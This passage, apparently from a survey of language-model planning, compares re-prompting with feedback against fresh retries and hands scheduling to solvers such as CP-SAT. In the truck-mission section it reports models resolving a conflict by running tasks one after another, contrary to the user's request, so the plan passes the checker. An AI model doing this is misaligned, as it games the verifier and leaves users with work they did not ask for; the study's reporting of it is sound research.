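Extra attempts help even without feedback, so a rise in success over several rounds of re-prompting does not show that the feedback worked. Researchers have to give fresh retries the same budget and measure how much more success rises with feedback.

The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three small programming models up to eight retries on 378 short coding tasks. These are the percentages solved:

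| Model size (parameters) | One answer | Fresh retries | Failed program and a notice of failure | Failed program and test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |

For the smallest model, retries with test results scored 12.2 percentage points higher than a single answer but 6.1 points lower than fresh retries. For the largest model, the two kinds of retry scored about the same. Verma attributes the lower score to anchoring, a model's tendency to write nearly the same program again after seeing its failed one. When models saw their failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were near-copies, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. The gap shrank as the models improved, because copying a better first attempt does less harm.

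A larger model can also suffer from seeing its own failure. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, asked two models to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof exactly. The models had already failed once on each problem, and then had four independent attempts under each condition. The table gives the number of problems they solved:

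| What the new prompt contains | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task and a request for a proof | 45 | 34 |
| The error message | 41 | 30 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The harm came from the models' own failed proofs, since a failed proof of another theorem was almost harmless. For Qwen, the error message made up for most of the loss, mainly on 50 problems where the failed proof used outdated syntax and the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. The message helped mostly by undoing harm that a fresh retry would have avoided. Qwen ran without extended reasoning in these tests, so a reasoning model might copy less from a failed proof.

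### Railway puzzles with and without feedback

*Seeing Is Not Planning* has the closest comparison for plans whose parts compete for shared resources. In GPT-6.1 Terra's 540 runs, where the first answer worked 22.8% of the time, the researchers compared several ways of continuing from the same first answers, with five answers in total:

| What the model received after each failure | Solved within five answers (%) |
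|---|---|
| Three images of the failed run | 39.6 |
| The same three moments as text | 37.8 |
| Nothing, in a fresh retry | 36.5 |
| A notice that the plan failed | 36.1 |
| The type of error and the cells involved | 35.4 |

Feedback with images raised success by almost 17 points, but fresh retries alone raised it by nearly 14, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance. Feedback with images reliably beat the bare notice. Reporting the error type and location, as a verifier would most naturally do, didn't improve on either the notice or a fresh retry. Showing more images of the run didn't help either.

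Counting answers also leaves out the extra tokens that feedback uses, because a prompt with feedback includes the earlier answers and images. *Seeing Is Not Planning* therefore also compares the conditions by the number of tokens used per puzzle, including reasoning. Feedback with images was ahead at 20,000 tokens, but fresh retries overtook it before 30,000. At 40,000 tokens, fresh retries had solved 40.6% of the puzzles, feedback with images 39.1% and the bare notice 36.1%. The 1.5-point difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

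The comparison's rules slightly favor fresh retries at large budgets, because fresh retries could use up to 64 attempts while the other conditions stopped after five answers, even if tokens were left. At small budgets, where this limit matters less, feedback did better.

### Faults removed and plans repaired

Terra's first answer failed in 417 cases, and the researchers compared its first revisions to see what effect the feedback had. A revision clears a fault if the same car now passes safely through the place where it failed before.

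| Result for the 417 failed answers | Fresh retry | Notice of failure | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First revision clears the old fault | 70 | 111 | 175 |
| It clears the fault but fails elsewhere | 52 | 87 | 132 |
| It repeats the same failure | 79 | 68 | 20 |
| It is identical to the failed layout | 59 | 25 | 8 |
| It solves the puzzle | 33 | 39 | 56 |
| Puzzle solved by the fifth answer | 74 | 72 | 91 |

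Terra clearly used the images, clearing the fault 2.5 times as often as with a fresh retry and rarely repeating the same mistake. But when it cleared the fault, it solved the puzzle only about a quarter of the time, with or without images. The feedback helped Terra find the fault but didn't make the rest of the layout any more likely to work.

In one puzzle, two cars each have to stop at their own station and then reach the engine in the right order. Terra changed a single cell in each revision, and none of its attempts worked. Every change removed the previous failure but caused a new one elsewhere, just as moving the fish into an occupied oven saves three minutes but creates a conflict over the oven.

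Feedback's whole advantage came from the first revision. With images, Terra solved 56 puzzles on its second answer when given feedback and 33 when it started again. Over the next three answers, it solved another 35 with feedback and 41 with fresh retries. Some of this narrowing is expected, because Terra had already solved more of the easier puzzles with feedback, but the later rounds showed no sign of a further advantage from feedback.

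### The same puzzles fail again

The effect of retries has to be measured in a control experiment, because an estimate based on the first-answer success rate can be far too high. If Terra had a 22.8% chance on every puzzle and its attempts were independent, five attempts would solve 1 − (1 − 0.228)<sup>5</sup>, or about 73%, of the puzzles. Fresh retries solved 36.5%, half as many.

The second answers show the same gap. If the 417 fresh retries had succeeded at a rate of 22.8%, about 95 would have worked, but only 33 did. The failures cluster on certain puzzles, as expected in a set that deliberately mixes easy and hard ones.

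A rough model gives an idea of how strong the clustering is. Suppose Terra could never solve some of the puzzles and had the same chance of solving each of the others. Terra would have to be able to solve about 37% of the puzzles, with a 62% chance on each attempt, to match both the 22.8% and the 36.5%. Retrying would be useless on the rest. The real division is less sharp, since longer series of retries solved a few more puzzles, but most of the benefit of starting again comes from puzzles that Terra already solves fairly often.

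GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the best repair rates in the benchmark, but neither was run with fresh retries, so their results can't show whether feedback works better than starting again. On the 200 hard puzzles, Sol repaired 58 of its 139 failed first answers (41.7%), and Astra repaired 24.8% of its own. On the mixed set, Sol repaired 72.6%. If every Sol attempt on the hard set had the same independent chance of success, four more attempts without feedback would have solved about 77% of the puzzles it first failed. The figure would be much lower if Sol's failures cluster on the same puzzles as strongly as Terra's do.

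Fresh retries turned 17.7% of Terra's failures into successes, and feedback with images did so for 21.8%, so most of the apparent repair came from trying again. This may not be true of Sol. Its layouts more often fail where the cars meet, so an image of the collision could help it more.

### Advice about the task or about the failure?

Even when feedback works better than fresh retries, the model may not be learning from its failure. Aphale and Singh (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. After a failure, another program gave the failure one of 14 labels and added a fixed piece of advice to the next prompt, for example that the robot must grasp an object before lifting it. The scene was then reset, and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

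Within five retries, the model corrected 85.3% of 252 failures when it received advice and 68.3% when it started again. Advice still did better when both methods had the same token budget. The model corrected 86.1% when Aphale and Singh substituted advice meant for a different kind of failure on the same task, and also when they gave it the same advice after every failure. The benefit apparently came from good general instructions, which did not need to match the mistake.

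Such instructions could just as well come before the first attempt. On 700 new scenes, a prompt with the fixed advice and slightly different wording raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, success reached 92.4%, about the same as the 89.6% with advice chosen after each failure.

General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. One piece of advice was to grasp objects at the center, but in one task the robot had to hold a nut by the rim. In that task, the advice lowered the rescue rate from 97.5% to 82.5%.

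A comparison with fresh retries therefore also needs a control in which the model receives a message about a different failure. None of the planning experiments described so far includes one. If GPT-4 solved more Blocksworld problems after a verifier named its first error, part of the gain could have come from being reminded of the rules.

### Rules the agent learns only by breaking them

The case for feedback is much stronger when the task description is incomplete. Suppose nobody has told the cook that the oven holds only one dish. The 45-minute dinner would then look valid, and a retry would probably produce it again. A message that the oven is full would give the cook a rule that they could not have worked out by thinking longer.

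*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind built from 307 household tasks. Each task has two types of hidden constraint, which are missing or unusable tools and the user's preferences. At the middle level of difficulty, a task has about 20 tool constraints and 22 preference constraints. The environment discloses a constraint only after a plan breaks it. For example, an agent asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might propose ironing it, learn that there is no iron at home, and then learn that the user doesn't want anything that gets very hot.

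A final plan succeeds only if it breaks no constraint and AI judges rate it highly for safety, physical plausibility and effectiveness. GPT-5 succeeded in 67.8% of tasks, GPT-5-mini in 61.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 34.5%. Models that uncovered more constraints per turn tended to do better, perhaps because they proposed more varied plans instead of making small changes to the old one.

The experiment does not include fresh retries, but its design would clearly put them at a disadvantage, because a model that starts again without any messages can avoid relying on a missing iron only by luck. A fairer comparison would give the restarted model a list of the constraints disclosed so far, but not the failed plans. That would separate the value of the new information from the effect of seeing old attempts, which was harmful in the programming and theorem experiments.

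Even with information this useful, a model may revise its plan badly. On average, the ten models broke an already disclosed constraint about 0.8 times per task. Repeating the full list of constraints at every turn led to more plans that met them all, but it raised overall success by less than 3% for three of the four models in that test. A plan could meet every constraint and still fail to remove the wrinkles.

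When the agents received comments on the quality of their failed plans, success rose by around 10%, but the share of plans that met every constraint fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones. Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest that the models focus on the latest comment and neglect earlier ones. *Seq@K* (2026) describes the same problem in other tasks, where many revisions satisfied every request in the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met.

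### Messages that lead back to a decision

The railway messages reported where a run failed. A message that also identifies the decisions involved should be more useful. The best evidence comes from plans with real timing constraints. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, had language models plan missions for groups of machines such as trucks, drones and robotic arms. The model assigns each task to a machine and decides which tasks run in sequence or in parallel. Another program then tries to compute the movements.

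If it finds none, it reports the broken requirement and the tasks involved. For example, it may report that two parallel tasks need the same robotic arm. In a simpler version, the model learns only that an error has occurred, but can replan just as many times. These are the percentages of missions completed over 140 runs per model and version:

| Model | Detailed report | Notice of an error | No replanning |
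|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 63.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 81.4 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4 | 65.0 | 42.1 |

For GPT-5, replanning after a bare notice that the plan had failed added 9 points, and including details of the failure added another 24. Both versions allowed the same number of rounds, so extra attempts cannot easily explain the second gain. However, the test did not include starting again without the failed plan, which could work better than a bare notice if the model repeats much of that plan. On the railway puzzles, a bare notice and starting again gave about equal results.

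In one mission, the model needed two rounds of feedback to find a valid plan. Two trucks, each moving at one meter per second, had to reach their destinations within 20 seconds and stay at least a meter apart. In the first plan, both trucks reached a crossing at the same moment. The feedback identified the distance rule and the two drives. The model then sent the trucks on detours, but one detour was 37 meters long, so that truck missed the deadline. After the second round of feedback, the model met both rules with two 20-meter routes that share a stretch of road at different times.

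In other runs, the model removed the collision by having the trucks drive one after the other, although the user had asked for them to move in parallel. The new plan was safe and the program could carry it out, so the program returned no further error message. Dai and colleagues caught such cases only because they also checked the results against the original request. With GPT-5, the program found workable movements in 91.4% of the runs, but only 87.9% passed this second check.

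A model can easily resolve almost any resource conflict by scheduling tasks one after another. If the verifier checks only for conflicts, this plan passes even when the user wanted the tasks to overlap. A model that starts again can also drop a requirement, but it has no conflict report pushing it to do so.

The critic that Liu and colleagues built for Qwen3.5-9B goes further in tracing failures to their causes. Its three rounds of correction produced an average gain of about 9 points. The gain was 20 points on a set of elevator problems and 18 on package deliveries, but less than 2 on three of the eight kinds of task, where the first plan already worked at least 95% of the time.

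It is unclear how much of this came from the causal messages, because the local corrections and complete rewrites that were compared both used similar messages. Liu and colleagues did not test a simpler message or fresh retries after the first plan. They had also trained the model on plans deliberately broken in the ways the critic detects, by removing a needed action, changing the order or inserting a harmful step.

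Their tests of the untrained model include a rough comparison with starting again. With three outputs per problem, the model solved 34.8% of problems when it criticised and refined its own answer, but 45.8% when it wrote independent answers and chose the most common one.

*Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2027) addresses the effort of finding a cause in a long record. Its method estimates how errors spread through the steps of a failed plan, selects a small connected group of steps that causes the later errors, and shows the model only that group. On artificial plans, it matched repairs that used the whole record with as little as a seventh of the tokens per successful repair. But the method needs a measure of the error at each step, and every step in a schedule may look correct, as in the dinner that ends at minute 60, where no single action is wrong.

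### When to repair and when to start again

Feedback is worth using when it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the cost. For example, if a revision with feedback is twice as likely to succeed as a fresh retry on the same problem, it is worth using as long as it costs less than twice as much. On its first revision, Terra solved 1.7 times as many puzzles using feedback with images as it did using fresh retries. In later rounds this ratio fell, and the growing record of earlier answers made each revision cost more, so fresh retries could catch up at equal cost.

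Feedback should have the largest advantage over starting again when it contains information the model cannot work out from the task, such as a missing iron or an undocumented limit on the oven. It should also work better when a new attempt would almost certainly repeat the mistake and the feedback identifies the choice that caused it. Both conditions probably held in many of the missions that Dai and colleagues tested, because a model cannot easily predict where two trucks will meet.

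Starting again is better when the model already solves similar problems fairly often, since its next attempt may work. It is also better when the feedback message identifies only a symptom, or when the parts of the plan depend on each other so closely that any local change causes a new conflict. Terra's railway layouts had both of these problems.

The two approaches can also be combined by keeping the feedback and discarding the failed attempt. Aphale and Singh's results with robot programs suggest that this can work. The model fixed 85.3% of the failures when it wrote a new program with the advice in its prompt, but only 21.4% when it had to edit the failed program. The wording of the request also changed, so the old program may not be the only reason for the difference. In contrast, Liu and colleagues found that a specially trained model gained more from small corrections than from rewriting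 the plan.

Further revision rarely helps after many failed attempts. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised texts to meet exact requirements, such as a set length. Of 144 cases still unsolved after 8 revisions, only 12 succeeded by the 32nd. Judging by Terra's results, one informed revision followed by a fresh start would probably work better than four revisions in a row, but the railway experiments did not test this combination.

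For the one-oven dinner, whether to give feedback or start again depends on how the model's plans vary. If it seasons the fish first in one plan out of three, a few retries will probably find the 55-minute schedule. But a model that always starts with the potatoes will keep planning the same late dinner until it gets a message to change the order.

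## Giving the schedule to a solver, and repairing constraints instead of plans

With formalization, a solver chooses the oven order, so a model that would always start with the potatoes can still produce the 55-minute dinner if it writes down the rules correctly.

### The dinner as a list of constraints

The description begins with seven unknown numbers, the start times of the seven actions. The rules then restrict them:

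- Precedence: *t*<sub>chop</sub> + 10 ≤ *t*<sub>roast</sub>, *t*<sub>roast</sub> + 30 ≤ *t*<sub>plate potatoes</sub>, *t*<sub>season</sub> + 5 ≤ *t*<sub>bake</sub> and *t*<sub>bake</sub> + 15 ≤ *t*<sub>plate fish</sub>.
- Maximum delay: *t*<sub>plate fish</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>bake</sub> + 15 + 2.
- Oven: roasting and baking must not overlap.
- Cook: chopping, seasoning, washing up and the two plating jobs must not overlap.
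- Deadline: every action ends by minute 57.
- Objective: make the latest end time as early as possible.

CP-SAT, a free solver in Google's OR-Tools software, accepts such a description almost line by line and has a built-in "no overlap" rule for the oven and the cook. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) explains that the solver alternates between propagation and search. Propagation removes start times that the constraints rule out. When no more can be removed, the solver tries a choice, and if that leads to a contradiction, it records a rule that prevents the same dead end.

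For the dinner, propagation can settle the whole order. The potatoes must be in the oven by minute 22 to reach the plate by minute 57, and the fish must be in by minute 37. The potatoes cannot go in before minute 10, so if they went first, the oven would be busy until minute 40, too late for the fish. So the fish goes first. It has to come out by minute 22, so it must go in by minute 7, and the cook has to start seasoning it by minute 2, which leaves no time to chop beforehand. The washing-up fits only between plating the fish and plating the potatoes.

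With a deadline of minute 54, the same reasoning rules out both oven orders, and the solver reports that no schedule exists.

### CP-SAT and PDDL2.1

Planning researchers more often use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Version 2.1, from 2003, includes durations. PDDL describes each action by the conditions it needs and its effects. To make roasting wait for chopping, the model has to declare a fact such as "potatoes chopped", make it an effect of chopping, and make it a condition of roasting. For the oven, it needs a fact such as "oven free", which roasting and baking each require, remove at the start and restore at the end. The goal must also mention the washing-up, because a planning program can leave out any action that the goal does not need.

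In their 2026 study of auto-formalization, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on AsyncPlan-XXL. For CP-SAT, the models did not write a program. They filled in a short form with the actions, durations and precedence rules, and ordinary code passed it to the solver. For PDDL2.1, they wrote the full planning files, which went to a solver called OPTIC. These are the averages for four models, in percent:

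| Actions | CP-SAT: correct plan | CP-SAT: right makespan | PDDL2.1: correct plan | PDDL2.1: right makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93 | 98 | 13 | 60 |
| 10 | 99 | 100 | 12 | 72 |
| 30 | 99 | 100 | 4 | 52 |
| 50 | 97 | 98 | 6 | 46 |
| 70 | 90 | 96 | 1 | 26 |
| 100 | 83 | 96 | 0 | 20 |
| All sizes | 94 | 98 | 5 | 45 |

The same models produced correct 100-action schedules only 5% of the time on their own, but 83% of the time with CP-SAT. Three models scored between 94% and 100% with the solver, while GPT-5-mini lowered the average with 41%. GPT-5-mini still got the makespan right in 86% of these tasks, probably because many of its mistakes were wrong durations for actions with time to spare.

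The solver adds little on small tasks. On AsyncHow, CP-SAT raised the share of correct answers from 94.4% to 97.5%, but PDDL2.1 lowered it to 79.3%.

A chocolate cake recipe shows how a model can make mistakes when writing a task in PDDL2.1. The flour has to be sifted, whisked and then baked with the other ingredients, which takes 53 minutes. Preheating the oven and greasing the pans can happen during that time. GPT-5-mini added a rule that baking must wait for the oven and the pans, which is sensible in a real kitchen but was not part of the task. This lengthened the plan to 62 minutes. With the CP-SAT form, the same model copied the three stated rules correctly.

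The 5% figure for PDDL2.1 is probably too low. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the PDDL files contained only about 10% of the precedence rules and 1% of the goals. Yet 45% of the files gave the right makespan, which files missing that much would rarely do. In the published example of an incomplete goal, the goal does require all five steps to be done, and lacks only a second set of markers for the same steps. The scoring may therefore have rejected some sound files. On makespan alone, CP-SAT still leads by 98% to 45%.

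To separate misunderstanding from trouble with the notation, Zhang and colleagues divided the work. The model listed the actions, durations and order in a neutral format, and code then wrote the specification. As a further check, they gave the code the correct list, with no language model involved. These are the percentages of correct plans for tasks with 10 to 100 actions:

| How the specification came about | CP-SAT | PDDL2.1 |
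|---|---|---|
| The model wrote it | 83.4 | 0.1 |
| The model listed the task and code wrote it | 92.8 | 79.3 |
| Code wrote it from the correct list | 100 | 83.9 |

The models had understood most of the tasks but could not write long PDDL files in which every condition, effect and goal matched. Even with a correct list, about 16% of the PDDL2.1 tasks failed because of problems converting the list to PDDL and reading the plan back from OPTIC. CP-SAT's gain in this test is less certain, since models that wrote the CP-SAT form directly had scored about 94% at the same sizes in the main experiment.

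### Stations and robots

The advantage was just as large when actions had to share equipment. On Robo Challenge, CP-SAT produced correct plans for 98.8% of the tasks, PDDL2.1 for 51.1% and direct planning for 39.8%. CP-SAT stayed above 96% in all seven groups of tasks. PDDL2.1 did almost as well on the easy and medium tasks, but solved only 6.2% of the tasks when every action needed a robot and none when the model had to choose among dishes.

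In the CP-SAT form, a single entry limits the fryer's capacity to one item. The prompt told the models to leave the order at each station to the solver. A model therefore could not make the mistake Gemini 3 Flash made when it planned directly, which was to put the potato into the fryer while the fish was still in it.

Someone had to design that form, though. It has fields for stations, robots, waiting times, stock limits and optional dishes, which are the features that Robo Challenge tests. The 98.8% shows that small models can fill in a well-designed form for a known kind of problem, but not that they could design one for a new kind.

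### When the task changes during the run

In Online Robo Challenge, Zhang and colleagues added two or three events to each task, such as a new order or a deadline. In one task, the robot is grilling chicken for a sandwich when an order arrives at 2.29 seconds for an item that needs cutting, and another at 5.17 seconds for an item that needs grilling. The grill holds one item and the chicken occupies it until 10 seconds, so the grilling order has to wait.

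At first, the model rewrote the specification for all the remaining work after every event. Its prompt included the current time and lists of the finished and running actions. In a second version, the model returned only the change, for example a new item or a new time limit. A program kept the finished actions and the start times of the running ones, and CP-SAT rescheduled the rest. These are the percentages of correct plans:

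| Model | No events | Specification rewritten | Only the change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.3 | 25.0 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.9 | 3.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 97.9 | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Average | 98.8 | 46.1 | 84.5 |

Most of the average gain comes from GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which often wrote specifications that the program could not accept. In one case, an event arrived while a potato was boiling. GPT-5-mini correctly inferred that mashing had to wait and wrote a rule linking mashing to boiling. But boiling was already under way and no longer on the list of actions to schedule, so the program rejected the whole specification. An earliest start time for mashing would have worked. Rewriting was even less successful in PDDL2.1, where 0.7% of the plans were correct.

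The input format also favored the second version, in which the model returned only the change. There the model received the event in JSON, the same structured format as its answer, whereas it read the updated task in words when it rewrote the specification. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having less to translate.

Still, updating a constraint avoids several problems with re-prompting a model with a failed plan. Suppose the cook finds at minute 15 that the fish needs two more minutes in the oven. The model changes one duration from 15 to 17 minutes. The solver keeps the seasoning and chopping as they happened, takes the fish out at minute 22, moves the washing-up to minute 27 and has the potatoes on the plate at minute 57, just in time. The model does not have to work out which decision caused a failure, and its prompt contains no old plan that it might copy. The solver also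 applies all the recorded constraints again, so it cannot remove one clash by creating another, as GPT-6.1 Terra often did in the railway puzzles.

If the fish needed three more minutes, no schedule would meet the deadline. The solver could report this, but the cook would have to decide whether to serve dinner late or change the menu.

Most of the remaining failures in Online Robo Challenge are in the 20 tasks where the system has to pick a new set of dishes that fits the time and ingredients left. Gemini 3 Flash solved 120 of the 140 tasks (85.7%), which is the score it would get by solving all the other tasks and none of these 20.

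### Exact answers to the wrong problem

A solver follows its specification exactly, even when the specification is wrong. If the model leaves out the two-minute limit on the fish, CP-SAT may schedule the washing-up from minute 15 to 25 and the plating of the fish afterwards. The solver reports this 55-minute plan as optimal, although the fish will be cold. If the model leaves out the oven rule, the solver returns the impossible 45-minute dinner. Both plans would also pass a verifier built from the same specification.

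Small additions to a task can cause such errors. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to puzzles about stacking blocks or finding a coin in a house, such as a requirement to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. Models either planned directly or wrote a specification in one of four formal languages. The extra sentence often halved the success rate with both approaches, and even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost around 30%.

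The rule about the yellow block is hard to express in ordinary PDDL because it concerns what happens next. The model has to invent a fact that means "the yellow block must move now" and use it to block every other action. Models did worse with PDDL3, which has special syntax for constraints, than with ordinary PDDL because they made more errors in writing it. When the models could revise their code up to three times using error messages, the remaining errors were mostly errors of meaning, since a specification that omits a rule may still run without an error.

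In this study, direct planning generally did better than formalization, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The puzzles have no durations or shared equipment, and the four languages tested did not include CP-SAT's. Formalization held up better when the puzzles had 50 blocks or used meaningless names, but the extra sentence removed most of that advantage too.

Scheduling problems show a similar dependence on what the model has to write. Sharma and Sharma gave 13 models 300 job-shop and project-scheduling problems in words. The models either wrote the schedule or wrote a complete program for CP-SAT, with one attempt each. The researchers also created SDDL, a small language with seven kinds of statement, which a program translates for the solver. They checked every schedule against the original problem. The table shows the percentage of feasible schedules for six of the models,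 and how often the runs with CP-SAT programs broke down:

| Model | Direct planning | CP-SAT program | SDDL | CP-SAT runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 56.7 | not tested | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 51.7 | not tested | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 53.3 | not tested | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0 | 12.0 | not tested | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 21.7 | 55.3 | 62.7 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 28.3 | 66.7 |

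The solver helped ten of the 13 models, some of them greatly. For GPT-5.5 it made no clear difference to feasibility, but it did make the feasible schedules shorter. Those GPT-5.5 wrote itself were typically 37% longer than the best known, while those from its CP-SAT programs typically matched the best known. Only 5% of its CP-SAT runs broke down, so most of its failures came from programs that ran but produced an invalid schedule or none.

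Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing from writing CP-SAT programs but more than doubled its score with SDDL, where it only had to name the tasks, resources and order. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) similarly limits the language model's choices by giving it predefined solver functions to call, and lists physically impossible models among the errors this is meant to prevent. Such limits also reduce the range of problems that can be expressed. None of SDDL's seven kinds of statement sets a maximum delay, so SDDL could not express the rule that keeps the fish hot.

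Having the model describe the task twice and comparing the results can catch a wrong specification. Dai and colleagues' system for trucks, drones and robotic arms does this before it computes any movements. The model writes a plan and a set of logical rules for the mission, and a program checks them for contradictions. In one case the plan had a robotic arm unloading a truck while it was still driving, but the model's own rules required the truck to arrive first. Without this check, GPT-5's success rate fell from 87.9% to 73.6%, while the other two models lost about 3 points each. The check cannot help if the model misreads the request the same way both times.

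### A language model that adjusts a scheduler

An ordinary program can also apply the scheduling rules while a language model only tunes the program's settings. Zakerian (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, using simulations of self-driving cars that send computing tasks to nearby servers. The tasks include urgent ones, such as detecting obstacles, and non-urgent ones, such as updating a map.

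The basic scheduler collects 40 tasks at a time, takes the urgent ones first in order of deadline, and sends each to the server that can finish it soonest. It completed 90.2% of the urgent tasks on time, more than any of 15 alternatives. Much of its advantage came from collecting a batch of tasks before assigning any.

Agents based on Claude Haiku, a small model, then adjusted settings such as how to break ties and when to drop less urgent tasks. As a control without language, Zakerian used a bandit algorithm, a simple statistical rule that tries different settings and favors those that have worked best. These are the percentages of urgent tasks completed on time when something went wrong halfway through:

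| Scheduler | Surge of 40 urgent tasks | Server outage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 75.7 | 88.1 |
| Bandit | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| Language-model agents for each batch | 76.3 | 88.2 |
| The same, with a language-model monitor | 76.3 | 88.1 |

Under a steady load, neither kind of adjustment helped. The language model made a statistically significant difference only in the surge, where it gained about half a percentage point out of the seven that a perfect schedule could have gained.

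Zakerian attributes the gain to the model's ability to take the situation into account, because the bandit gained nothing. But the bandit, like the monitor, could change its settings only every second batch, while the agents that produced nearly all the gain acted on every batch, so more frequent adjustment may explain part of the difference. The model also took three seconds on average to reply, which is too slow for a real system of this kind, and such a system would often have to continue with its old settings. For small, fast decisions like these, a language model adds little to a good fixed rule.

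### Agents that choose their own method

Most tests of direct planning forbid tools, but many agents in 2026 can write and run programs. Zheng and colleagues found that models with optional access to code used it most on demanding tasks with many tool calls, where it also helped most, and often did without it on easy ones. Developers also train models to use solvers. In one part of the training for *SAT-RL* (2026), the prompt requires the model to use a particular solver on logic problems, while the prompts for the final tests don't mention any solver.

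The best evidence on scheduling comes from Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*. They gave Claude models a computer, a problem file and a target, and let them work alone for up to five hours. The agents could use OR-Tools only if they installed it. Most wrote their own search programs, but some used the CP-SAT solver in OR-Tools, and one used it to prove that its schedule for a 250-operation problem was the shortest possible.

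The largest problem had 100 jobs that each visit 1,000 machines, so nearly five million pairs of operations must not overlap. The best published schedule, from a commercial solver, took 533,080 units of time. No schedule can be shorter than the longest job, which takes 522,298 units.

In the most successful session, Claude Opus 5 began with a schedule of 593,321 units and wrote four programs to shorten it, with almost no effect. After 42 minutes, it instead fixed a target length and calculated the total delay each job could have without exceeding that target. This gave every operation a window of permitted start times. The program then moved operations within their windows until no two overlapped on a machine, lowered the target and began again. The fixed finishing time narrowed the choices, as the deadline at minute 57 did in the dinner example. The session reached 527,000 units in 102 minutes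 and cost about $10.

This was the best of 16 sessions. Five of the six sessions with Opus 5 beat the commercial record, but none of the ten with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did. Albrecht and colleagues then ran the agent's program, unchanged, on all ten problems of the same type, and it improved on the best known schedule for each. CP-SAT had reached only 554,381 units on the original problem in ten minutes. For problems this large, an agent may therefore do better to write a specialized program than to call a general solver.

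The agents were less consistent on a smaller problem with 500 operations, where the best known schedule took 412 units. Ten sessions with Opus 5 had a target of 411. Two met it, with schedules of 404 and 411 units, and the other eight ended between 415 and 479. In three sessions, the agent itself ended the work after using 4% to 7% of its time.

These agents received their constraints in an exact file, so they did not have to extract them from a conversation, and an independent program checked every schedule. The results show that a strong agent can find or build a suitable solver without being told to. They do not establish how often an agent would do this for someone who only describes a dinner, or whether it would include the two-minute limit on the fish.
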